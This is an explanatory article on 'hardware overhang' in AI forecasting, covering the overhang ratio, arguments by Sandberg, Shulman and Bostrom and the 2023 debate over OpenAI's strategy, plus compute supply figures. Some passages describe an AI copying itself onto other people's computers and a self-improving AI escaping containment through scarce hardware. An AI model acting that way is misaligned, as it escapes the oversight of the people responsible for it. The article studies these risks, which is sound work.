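# Hardware overhang and the case for advancing AI software while hardware is scarce

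## What hardware overhang means

In AI forecasting, a hardware overhang is a situation in which the world already has far more computing hardware than one powerful AI system needs when someone works out how to build such a system. The developer can then run thousands or millions of copies at once, run the system faster, or enlarge it, without waiting for new hardware. Anders Sandberg used the term this way in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a talk he and Carl Shulman had just given.

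Some people conclude from the idea of hardware overhang that developers should advance AI software early, while hardware is scarce. They reason that if the software for powerful AI arrives then, only a few costly copies can run at first, so failures should be smaller and easier to correct than if hardware were plentiful. People worried about the dangers of AI have made this argument for a decade or so, according to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that rejects the argument. The main counterargument is that better software also reduces the hardware a dangerous system needs.

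### Compute, training and inference

Compute is computing work, or the capacity to do it. Researchers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication, and the capacity in chips. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which carry out many operations at once. Because chips differ in power, estimates often convert them to the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reported in its newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chip makers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025.

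Developers use compute for training, inference and research. Training happens once and produces the model. For weeks or months, thousands of chips adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training data. Inference means running the finished model, which uses more compute every time somebody uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers use for each of the three. The weights are a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy, so the supply of chips limits how many copies can run at once.

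Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a system gets from each unit of compute. It rises when researchers find a way to get the same result with fewer operations. Falling prices are a rough measure of how fast it is rising. A September 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023 on five standard tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Part of that fall presumably came from cheaper chips rather than better algorithms.

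Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years, and a fast one lasts months or less. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a forum post on the relevant chapter, he concluded that the effort will probably rise during takeoff and the difficulty will probably fall, so a fast or medium takeoff looks likely, though a slow one remains possible. The post finds this argument unconvincing.

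A surplus of hardware can affect both parts of Bostrom's fraction. It can run extra copies of an AI that can do research, which adds to the effort. And if a system improves simply by running on more chips, a stock of available chips makes the next improvement easy.

### How hardware and software combine

In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) distinguished four connections between hardware and software. First, faster hardware lets developers get more out of an existing algorithm, for instance by training a larger neural network on more data in a reasonable time. Second, better software lets them use more hardware at once by splitting a job over many machines. Brundage's example is DistBelief, which made large computing clusters usable for deep learning. Third, hardware and software can substitute for each other in speed, since either a faster machine or a more efficient algorithm finishes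 a task sooner. Fourth, more hardware speeds up the search for better algorithms by letting researchers run more experiments.

Brundage cites a 2013 analysis in which Katja Grace looked at several domains and found that better algorithms had contributed about 50 to 100% as much to performance as better hardware had.

A developer with spare chips can use them for more copies of an AI model, faster copies, a larger model or more experiments, depending on what the software allows. If nobody knows how to spread one copy over a thousand chips, the developer can use a thousand chips to run more copies, but not faster ones.

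### The definition and the overhang ratio

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, defines an overhang in its reference page *Hardware overhang* as a situation in which "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems" already exists by the time somebody develops the software. The hardware may be in use for other work, and its owners would then have to divert it. If they do, many powerful AI systems will probably exist as soon as one does.

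In the opposite case, the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive. The first powerful AI then costs a lot to run, and AI Impacts expects it to stay rare.

The two cases differ in degree, which a ratio can measure. Let H be the hardware available for running AI when the software arrives, and C the hardware that one copy needs. The overhang ratio, R = H/C, is the number of copies that can run straight away.

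Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips. If one copy of the new system needs all of them, R is 1, and running a second copy requires a second cluster. If a copy needs 1,000 chips, R is 100, about the staff of a medium-sized company. If a copy needs 10 chips, R is 10,000 on the first day. R can also fall below 1, in which case the cluster can't run even one copy at full speed.

R doubles if the number of chips doubles, or if a new algorithm halves C, the compute one copy needs. To estimate the size of an overhang, we therefore have to estimate C as well as count the world's chips.

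### Why a surplus can exist at all

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the scenario implausible. It argues that any AI that showed promise would already be running near the limit of the hardware its builders could plausibly get, and that a large reserve beyond that would require researchers to "leave money on the table".

A company that believes in a model will probably train it on about as many chips as it can afford. When training ends, those chips become free to run copies of the model, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes. Training takes so much more compute than running a single copy that there is surplus hardware even if no chips were idle the day before.

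*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 essay by a forum writer called devrandom, gives a numerical example. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. An H100 GPU can generate about 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, and devrandom assumes that one copy of the model needs 40. Each GPU can therefore run 50 copies, and the cluster can run 1.2 million. In terms of the ratio, H is 24,000, C is a fiftieth of a GPU and R is 1.2 million. At 30 tokens a second per copy, the same cluster could run 1.6 million. Llama 3 is not a human-level AI, but the essay assumes that the proportions would be similar for one. It concedes that the surplus would shrink if new methods led to smaller training clusters.

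A commenter on the AI Impacts blog got a much smaller figure by guessing that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs and that the model could run on about 8, which makes R 1,250. The models differ in size, but most of the gap probably comes from counting C in two different ways. Eight GPUs is a guess at the minimum needed to run the model, and those eight can serve many users at once. A fiftieth of a GPU is one copy's share of a busy chip, and a single copy couldn't run on that fraction alone. The minimum matters for a thief with stolen weights and little equipment, while the share matters for a developer with a full data centre.

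The same reader argued that the gap between training and inference compute widens as models grow. A model three times the size takes about three times as much compute to run and about nine times as much to train, because training compute depends on model size multiplied by the amount of training data, and developers tend to increase both together. The compute needed to produce one token depends on model size alone. If the training cluster grows in proportion to training compute, R at the end of training rises in proportion to model size. Models that reason at length before answering have the opposite effect, because they use more inference compute on every task.

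### Whose chips, and copies of what

H depends on who runs the system. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The world had perhaps 16 million in operation, or 12 million if buyers take six months rather than three to install them. A system that needed 1,000 H100s per copy would have an R of about 1,700 on OpenAI's hardware and about 16,000 on the world's.

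The smaller number is the better guide as long as the developer keeps the weights to itself and rents no more chips. That changes if someone steals or leaks the weights, or if the AI can copy itself to other people's computers. A reply to the reader on the AI Impacts blog explains that the mismatch between training and inference deserves attention because one training run can take the world from nobody having a capability to a situation where anyone with the weights can run many copies.

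Estimates of R for existing systems are already large. Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions if they used efficient open models. (An agent here is a model working on a multi-step task.) The wide range shows how uncertain C is, even for systems people use every day.

A copy also isn't equivalent to a worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* divided the tokens OpenAI's models process in a day by the tokens a person effectively processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing, and got about 7 million "digital workers". The figure holds only for tasks that AI can already do. An overhang of human-level AI would mean numbers of that order for nearly every task. That is a much stronger claim, and it assumes that the first human-level system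 would need no more hardware per copy than today's models do.

### Other things people mean by overhang

Writers also use the term, and its near-synonym "compute overhang", for several different things. *Taboo compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that researchers use incompatible definitions. When its writer asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, they gave different answers. The post recommends avoiding the term or defining it with each use.

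Some people use "overhang" to mean a sudden fall in C, which happens when somebody discovers an algorithm that uses existing computers far better than the old methods, which wasted most of what the machines could do. Under AI Impacts' definition, an overhang requires only that R is high when the software arrives, and R can become high without any such discovery, through years of steady chip production.

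In another sense of the term, there is an overhang if the leading labs could quickly make their largest training runs much larger. *Taboo compute overhang* proposes this as the best candidate for a standard definition, and debates about pausing AI tend to use it. According to Epoch's figures, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The newsletter describes the rest as headroom into which frontier labs can grow. Headroom does not measure how many copies of a finished model can run, because it does not depend on C.

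One commenter objected that this proposal has little to do with fast and slow takeoff, the context in which Bostrom had used the term. The commenter suggested distinguishing an overhang before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across tasks) from one after it. An overhang before AGI exists to the extent that researchers might find an algorithm sufficient for AGI before they have made their training runs as large as they can. An overhang after AGI is the additional intelligence that better algorithms could get from the compute used to build the first AGI.

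The most common answer among the friends was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this concept useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the claim means nothing until somebody specifies the methods. It argues that the relevant quantities for a forecast or decision are how much hardware a lab uses and how much it could use if it wanted to. A commenter restated the idea as the probability that researchers are one or a few easily found insights away from building AGI with far less compute than today's largest training runs use. That version seems meaningful, though hard to estimate.

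Some people use the term more loosely. Another commenter on *Taboo compute overhang* listed seven things they used it for, including the chance that a small group far from the leading labs makes the breakthrough and the chance that controls on compute would change the course of AI research. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) extends the idea to everything that was ready for AI to use before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, including chip factories that could switch products, digital text for training, and office work that people already did on computers.

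Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the size of a hardware overhang, because they use the term differently. Suppose a lab with 100,000 chips finishes a powerful new system. One copy needs 50,000 chips, and the lab could rent another 900,000 within a year. Ann, who follows AI Impacts' usage, sees almost no overhang, because only two copies can run today. Ben, who is thinking of training runs, sees a huge one, because the lab's next run could use ten times as many chips.

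Something similar seems to have happened with a real claim by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that in 2023 he gave hardware overhang as a reason for moving quickly, because AI that arrives sooner would arrive with less of an overhang. This looks backwards to somebody who thinks like Ben, since a lab that succeeds early will have left more room for larger training runs. A commenter on *Taboo compute overhang* found the claim straightforward under the definition that applies after AGI, and guessed that Altman might have meant that definition.

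The argument for advancing software early uses "hardware overhang" in Ann's sense and requires R to be low on the day the software arrives. Ben's facts are still relevant, because a lab that can rent 900,000 chips for training can rent them to run copies of the software instead, which would raise R from 2 to 20 within the year.

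## The argument that earlier AI would be safer

In October 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich that an early "singularity" would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. They used the term to mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) started from a forecast by several well-known AI researchers. Sandberg summarised his and Shulman's response to that forecast in *Why early singularities are softer*.

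### The hardware forecast and its weak step

The forecast begins with Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing power to double about every two years. If the trend continues, processors as powerful as a human brain will be cheap by about 2040. Within another 30 years somebody will write human-level AI to run on them, and that AI will set off an intelligence explosion by about 2070. (The paper's abstract allows two decades for the software and has human-level AI arriving before 2060.)

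The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a forecast of this kind in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He observed that AI programs tended to improve as quickly as researchers' machines got faster, and predicted that cheap machines would have the hardware to match the brain in the 2020s.

Sandberg thought the hardware trend pretty plausible. He found the explosion moderately plausible, since people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and since human brains did not evolve to do AI research. Critics usually attack the step between the two, from powerful hardware to AI, because people can have powerful computers without knowing how to program a mind.

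Much of the talk therefore dealt with how far better hardware had improved AI. According to *Why early singularities are softer*, there was a link, but it was weak in many fields. Faster machines had brought large gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger datasets. Cheap computers had also attracted clever people to computer science. But better software often produced larger gains. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved on a similar scale.

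Sandberg's explanation was that AI research has a serial bottleneck. It needs new algorithms, which are rare, and researchers often can't take the next step until they have the results of the last experiment. He guessed that 10,000 people working for one year could not match 1,000 people working for ten, although the total work is the same.

Other evidence is mixed. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, pointed out that chess programs' ratings had risen in a straight line for decades while computer speed and algorithms improved exponentially. Some readers objected that a straight line on the chess rating scale is exponential improvement. They have a point, because each fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. A *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity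 Hypothesis* attributes to him the view that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing returns in intelligence.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that software usually improved in small increments that formed a fairly smooth curve. This fits the serial bottleneck less well, because we would expect long flat stretches and sudden jumps if rare insights were holding a field back. All the evidence Sandberg had in 2010 also predates the large neural networks that companies now train on thousands of chips, so it is a poor guide to how much hardware limits AI today.

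### What each bottleneck implies

Sandberg assumed that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware its owners give it. On that assumption, the sharpness of an intelligence explosion depends on how much spare hardware exists when the AI arrives.

Suppose hardware is the bottleneck, so researchers know roughly how to build human-level AI and are waiting for a large enough machine. The first such AI will then run on something close to the largest system its makers can afford, which Sandberg pictured as a future counterpart of Google's servers or the Sequoia supercomputer. The makers will have little hardware left for a second copy. The overhang ratio R, the number of copies that can run at once, will be near 1 and can grow only as fast as they get more or better chips.

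If software is the bottleneck, chips become powerful enough to run a human-level AI before anyone knows how to write one. Hardware keeps improving during the years researchers spend looking for the missing idea, so when someone finds it, there are already enough machines to run many copies.

Chess went through something like this on a small scale. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The forum writer hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang*, reports that Stockfish, a modern chess program, reaches Deep Blue's playing strength on a desktop processor from 1994. So hardware good enough to beat Kasparov was on sale three years before the match, and what people lacked was the program. (Chess programs that use neural networks cope less well with slow machines.)

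Salamon (2011), writing from the Singularity Institute, where Shulman also worked, considered the speed of AIs as well as their number. Human brains run at a fixed rate, but people can move software to faster machines. If software is the last part of AI to be developed, she argued, the hardware available by then may be able to run it at far more than human speed.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the size of the surplus. Let a developer have a fixed budget that buys exactly enough hardware for one copy in year 0, and let the hardware that this budget buys double every two years. If the software arrives t years later and still needs the same amount of hardware, then

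R = 2^(t/2).

For a delay of 20 years, R is 2^10, or 1,024. The developer can run about a thousand copies on the first day, or perhaps one copy at up to a thousand times the speed if the software can use the extra hardware that way. If hardware doubles every three years instead of every two, the same delay gives an R of about 100.

The table compares a world where the software arrives as soon as the hardware suffices with one where it arrives 20 years later.

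| Year | Copies if the software arrives in year 0 | Copies if the software arrives in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 0 |
| 18 | 512 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 22 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

From year 20 onwards, the two worlds have the same number of copies. Early software still leads to a world with a thousand human-level AIs, but it gives people 20 years to get used to one, then two, then four. However, they have 20 years less to prepare for the first one.

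The left-hand column is probably too gentle, because it leaves out anything the AIs do to speed up progress themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a scenario in which AI systems improve their own software and become dramatically more capable on existing chips. The table also ignores the chips that become free when training ends. These can make R large on the first day, even if hardware was the bottleneck until the day before. Sandberg did not allow for them when he wrote that little would be left for extra copies.

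### Is a late but smooth arrival possible?

*Why early singularities are softer* uses the two cases to test which forecasts are consistent. People who are optimistic about software should expect an early explosion that at first grows only as fast as hardware does, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg thought it "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity".

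AI is unlikely to arrive both late and smoothly if brain-level hardware becomes cheap by around 2040, as the argument assumes, but one could reject that assumption. If human-level AI needs a million times as much computing power as the forecasters thought, hardware would need another 20 doublings, which would take 40 years at one doubling every two years. The software could be ready well before then, and AI would arrive late and smoothly. Hardware progress could also stall during the wait, so that no large surplus builds up.

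A third possibility follows from Grace's smooth curves. If AI software improves in small steps, each new system will be only slightly better than the last. R might be in the thousands when the first human-level AI arrives, but thousands of copies of a nearly human-level AI would already be at work. Sandberg's claim is strongest if the last obstacle is a single insight that quickly turns disappointing software into a human-level mind.

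### Two ways to bring the transition forward

Sandberg thought a sharp, unexpected transition would be dangerous because most societies would be unprepared and there would be little time to make the AIs docile. Developers would also be tempted to compromise on safety, since the first to succeed would gain so much. He considered building institutions in advance, and even slowing Moore's law, but expected little support for either. After decades of disappointing AI, few people would pay to maintain protections against a breakthrough that seemed unlikely.

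The remaining option is to bring the transition forward, for example by removing the software limits on AI now, while hardware is still scarce. *Why early singularities are softer* adds that this is presumably very hard, since somebody would have done it already if it were easy.

The other is to pursue whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. An emulation needs a lot of hardware, but its builders can copy a working brain instead of discovering how to design a mind. Sandberg thought that more work on scanning and the relevant neuroscience would speed it up immediately. If it succeeded early, scarce hardware would limit how many emulations could run. He also thought emulations might be easier to keep docile than other AI. But the neuroscience could stall while hardware accumulated, and emulations would then arrive with an overhang too.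 Work on emulation might also teach researchers enough about cognition to build ordinary AI. Sandberg considered that relatively good, since the AI would arrive while hardware still limited it.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, was less sure that emulation would help. He agreed that it might leave less of an overhang, because emulation produces intelligence less efficiently than well-designed AI. Each copy needs more hardware, so R is smaller for the same stock of chips. An AI might also be able to use all the available hardware for one giant mind, whereas emulations would surpass humans only in speed and numbers.

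Bostrom's main worry was that the world would have to go through two dangerous transitions, because ordinary AI would still be possible after emulation and would eventually be more powerful. The total risk is the risk from emulation plus whatever risk remains when AI follows. Emulations might reduce the later risk a good deal. If the leading project had a six-month lead and ran its emulations at 100,000 times human speed, they could work on AI safety for the equivalent of 50,000 years before facing any competition. But brain research might lead first to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows pieces of the brain's design without its human motives. Bostrom suspected that this would be less safe than AI that people designed from scratch.

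*Superintelligence* also leaves open whether emulation would lead to a slower takeoff. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the same chapter, suggests that it could lead to a faster one, because progress in emulation is unusually likely to be abrupt. Presumably this is because an almost finished emulation is of little use.

### The argument in four premises

The case for advancing AI software while hardware is scarce, which can be called the argument from scarce hardware, has four premises:

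1. Hardware limits AI more now than it will later.
2. The surplus of hardware when powerful AI arrives determines how many copies can run and how fast they run.
3. A smaller surplus makes failures less severe and easier to correct.
4. This gain outweighs the preparation time that people lose if powerful AI arrives earlier.

The first three premises support the descriptive conclusion that powerful AI would do less damage at first if it arrived early than if the same AI arrived late, when chips are plentiful. The practical conclusion that developers should speed up AI software also requires premise 4. It further assumes that they can do so, which Sandberg doubted.

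One can accept that earlier AI would arrive more softly and still reject the case for hastening it. Suppose that, with today's understanding of AI safety, a sharp arrival would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe and a soft arrival a 20% risk. If 20 more years of safety research would cut the risk of a sharp arrival to 10%, late AI would be safer despite arriving more sharply. If the research would cut that risk only to 35%, early AI would be much safer.

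Sandberg moved from the descriptive conclusion to a practical one, advising people to try to get an earlier transition if a late, sharp one is likely. He described the danger of having too little time during the transition but did not weigh it against the loss of time beforehand.

Each premise can fail separately. Premise 1, which is about the trend in hardware relative to AI's needs, would be false if chips were already plentiful. Premise 2 requires that the AI's owners be able to use the surplus. Someone could accept both and still reject premise 3, because they think one copy of a sufficiently capable AI is as dangerous as a thousand. Better algorithms weaken the case for both premises 1 and 3, because they reduce the hardware that each copy needs.

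### Bostrom's version

Bostrom accepted much of this reasoning but drew a different practical lesson from it. He tentatively concluded that faster progress in computer hardware is not good for the world.

He argued that overhangs depend on how long programmers have at each level of hardware. When hardware improves quickly, they spend fewer hours exploring what a given year's machines can do before better ones replace them, so they are less likely to discover a successful approach at the lowest level of hardware where it could work. If they find it ten years after hardware reaches that level, R will be 32 with hardware that doubles every two years and 1,024 with hardware that doubles every year.

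Bostrom thought that an overhang makes takeoff faster, which leaves people less opportunity to respond. He thought it also makes a self-improving AI harder to contain. One way to contain such an AI is to limit the hardware it can take over, but it needs fewer processors when each one is faster. He also thought that good hardware lets people build AI with less skill, and might encourage developers to search through huge numbers of designs by brute force instead of designing one they understand. The resulting AI could be harder to control.

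Bostrom also saw an advantage in an overhang. A faster takeoff makes it more likely that one project will end up far ahead of the rest and form what he called a singleton, a single authority at the top level of decision-making. A singleton could end wars, arms races and other coordination failures between rival powers. If those dangers are bad enough after the transition, Bostrom wrote, it might be worth accepting more risk during it. This bears on premise 3, because a small hardware surplus may make the first failures milder but may also leave competing AI powers whose later failures nobody can prevent.

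Bostrom's lesson was about slowing hardware, which he doubted anyone could influence much. He did not recommend speeding up software to get ahead of it. On timing he mostly favoured delay, because it allows more work on the control problem, which is how to make a superintelligent AI do what its makers want. Researchers had found most of the best ideas on it within the past decade or so, and he thought significant progress might continue for a century if the problem turned out to be very hard. He called this "a very strong consideration against extremely early arrival dates". Delay would also give humanity time to become wiser and better at cooperating, if one is optimistic about such trends. So he came close to accepting premises 2 and 3 while rejecting premise 4.

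He did describe circumstances in which earlier would be better. Superintelligent AI could protect people from other dangers, such as pandemics and weapons based on nanotechnology, so waiting is dangerous if those threats are very large. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both it and AI, whereas AI that comes first and goes well can deal with nanotechnology. Speed also looks better to somebody who counts only the interests of people who are alive today or will exist regardless, because almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless some technology saves them.

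*Superintelligence 27* reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who thought Bostrom might be underestimating dangers other than AI. There are about 10^22 observable stars and no visible alien civilisations, so something seems to stop life from spreading through space. A hostile AI that colonised the universe would be as visible as the aliens who built it. If whatever stops civilisations lies in our future, it is probably not that kind of AI, and it may happen before AI arrives. A commenter replied that an AI could destroy its makers without colonising space. The objection gives some support to premise 4, but it rests on very uncertain reasoning about an unidentified hazard.

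### The 2023 version

By 2023 the argument had become part of a debate about OpenAI's strategy. In a forum post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two writers outside the company tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind its stated preference for AGI that arrives soon and takes off slowly. They wanted to present the best version of the case, though they did not fully believe it.

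They first argued that a slow takeoff without sudden jumps is safer because it gives governments and safety researchers time to react and lets developers use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. They agreed that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be even better in the abstract, but they favored AGI soon because they thought it made a slow takeoff more likely.

Scarce hardware is only one of their reasons for thinking earlier AI would be safer. They thought the overhang was plausibly lower in 2023 than it would be later, because a technical advance or a surge in investment could suddenly increase the supply of compute. By overhang they seem to have meant room for larger training runs rather than for more copies of a model, because they also wrote that a moratorium on large runs would directly increase it. They conceded in a footnote that the overhang might not be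 lower in 2023 than later if competition between developers intensified.

Their other reasons concern cooperation. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading labs, all Western, and most acknowledged that AI might be dangerous. Such a group could agree to slow down at a critical moment more easily than a larger and more varied one. These reasons would hold even if the overhang stayed the same size, so the 2023 case can hold without premise 1, although it then has little to do with hardware.

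The post addresses premise 4 by claiming that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Safety researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems, regulators can respond to something that exists, and the public can learn to live with AI by using it. A leading lab might therefore do better to use up the available overhang now, even though AGI would arrive sooner.

We can write this as a condition. If hurrying costs T months before takeoff and adds G months during it, and a month during takeoff is worth v times as much as a month before, hurrying pays when

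v × G > T.

One commenter guessed that a policy of going slower would gain six months now and lose three later. Hurrying would then be worthwhile if v is above 2. Another commenter guessed that v is 10 for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The formula leaves out the possibility that hurrying loses months before takeoff and gains none during it, in which case hurrying would not be worthwhile at any value of v.

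That possibility led one commenter to object that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. The commenter argued that the speed depends mostly on the technology, and that companies mainly have the power to make AGI come somewhat sooner. A reader who favoured hurrying replied with two hypothetical worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast whatever anyone does and alignment is hard, so the chance of survival is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they don't. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is only tricky, and accelerating raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. Nearly all of that difference comes from the increase from 5% to 50%, which already assumes that premises 1 to 4 are true in the second world.

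### Cheap hardware and the number of developers

Cheap hardware also increases the number of people who can build dangerous AI. This concern is separate from how many copies one developer can run. Even if R were 1 for every developer, there could still be a thousand developers.

Suppose building a dangerous system takes $10 billion of computing, which a few companies and governments can afford. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same system will cost about $10 million after 20 years, which many thousands of firms, universities and criminal groups could afford. Better algorithms would bring the cost down sooner.

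Bostrom expected an overhang to help small projects catch up with large ones, because being able to afford more powerful computers would matter less. He thought this might increase the danger if large projects are more likely to solve the control problem and to have acceptable aims. More competitors can also make a race more severe, because each fears being overtaken. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that heavy use of computing makes it obvious who is developing advanced AI, but that this may stop being true if enough time passes.

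The concern is a reason to prefer early AI if the few developers who can afford it at first are more careful than those who would come later, and if they can agree on rules. But early arrival does not stop the price of computing from falling afterwards. In the example, thousands of groups can still afford the system in year 20, and by then they may also be able to copy the first developers' published methods or stolen weights. A slow takeoff makes this spread more likely, as the 2023 post acknowledges, because no lab gets far enough ahead to shut the others out. While computing is still expensive, the first developers and their governments would have to build defences or gain control over who can obtain large amounts of it.

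## Is hardware scarcer now than it will be later?

The argument for advancing AI software while hardware is scarce depends on the premise that hardware limits AI more now than it will later. "Scarce" can mean at least three things here, and the argument works with only one of them. The premise therefore needs testing, even though companies are adding chips so quickly that it can seem obvious.

### Three kinds of scarcity

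Absolute scarcity means the world has fewer chips now than it will have later. Market scarcity means customers want more computing than suppliers can provide at current prices, so prices rise and customers queue. Scarcity relative to need means the available hardware can run only a few copies of a dangerous system, so the overhang ratio, R = H/C, is low.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and paying customers keep all of them busy. Rents are rising and new customers have to wait. The developer then finishes a system that needs 100 chips per copy. If it drops its customers, it can run 1,000 copies, the same number as if the chips had been idle. Now suppose demand has collapsed and half the chips are idle, but each copy of the new system needs 80,000 chips. The developer can still run only one copy, even though chips are plentiful by market standards.

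The total number of chips also matters only through its effect on R, the ratio of available hardware to the hardware each copy of an AI system needs. If the world's stock of chips triples while the hardware each copy needs rises tenfold, R falls by 70%, even though there are more chips than ever. A chip shortage can lower R for a developer that has to rent hardware, because a fixed budget then buys less of it, but it does little to restrain a developer that already controls a large cluster.

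Premise 1 must therefore mean that R is lower now than it will be later. Whether this is true depends on H, which is fairly easy to track, and on C, which falls as algorithms improve and rises as models get larger.

### How fast the supply is growing

By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the largest was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. By May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000. If construction goes to plan, Meta's Hyperion will have the equivalent of about 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

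Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares sites by the electrical power available to their computing hardware. In November 2026 the largest was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene had 824. About one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of these three could be different. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

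By Epoch AI's estimate, the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, while the computing power OpenAI uses grew about fourfold. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised their capital spending from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, with $600 billion to $700 billion projected for 2026. By July 2026 the four were on course to exceed $725 billion, according to the newsletter Uncompressed Intel, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised its own plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output.

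Besides money, companies adding hardware are limited by power, land, buildings and supply chains. The investor Tomasz Tunguz has collected complaints from the heads of large technology companies. Satya Nadella said Microsoft lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling that are ready for chips. In February 2026 Alphabet's Sundar Pichai listed power, land and supply chains among his worries, and Intel's Lip-Bu Tan expected no relief until 2028.

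Memory chips are also scarce. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Steve Newman of Second Thoughts cites an analyst's forecast that AI will take more than half of the world's production capacity for DRAM, the standard type of memory chip, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. He also reports a common expectation that AI will use most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing by 2030. Supply could then no longer grow at today's rate, because few factories would be left to convert from other products.

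In 2025 Epoch AI gave another reason to expect a slowdown: larger projects take longer. It estimated that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years and that data centres of more than a gigawatt usually take several years. Its example was Hyperion, which it expected in late 2029 or 2030. The November 2026 ranking has Hyperion reaching its full planned power in 2028, so this delay may be shorter than Epoch expected.

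These limits would slow the growth of H without reversing it. Hardware is therefore scarce in the absolute sense, and will probably remain so for years, unless an event such as a conflict over Taiwan or a ban on new data centres interrupts supply. Any particular system has a fixed C, so its R should rise with H.

### Short supply and a large reserve

There was also a market shortage in 2026. In late March, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models reported hitting their five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Albergotti (2026) wrote on 1 April, in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, that several leading labs feared they had bought too little computing. A few months earlier, people had worried they were buying too much. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% during the year, and even four-year-old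 H100s became more expensive.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows why a world this short of chips can still have an overhang. It estimates how much text 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch adjusted its formula to match 111 real test runs.

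The number of tokens the chips could produce depends heavily on how much text the model has to read for each request. With 8,000 tokens of input, they could produce about 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 they could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000, which is more typical of long agent tasks, only 500 million. An outside estimate found that all AI providers together were processing about 5 billion tokens a second. So these chips alone could have handled all the world's AI use, at least if requests were short or medium-length.

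Shortages can arise anyway, because developers also need chips for training and research, and many customers want models that may take more hardware to run than Kimi. Demand is also growing faster than supply. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand, by rough measures, grows about tenfold. If both trends continue, demand will nearly triple relative to supply every year. Chips will become harder to get, even though the number of copies the world could run if it used all its chips for that purpose will more than triple each year.

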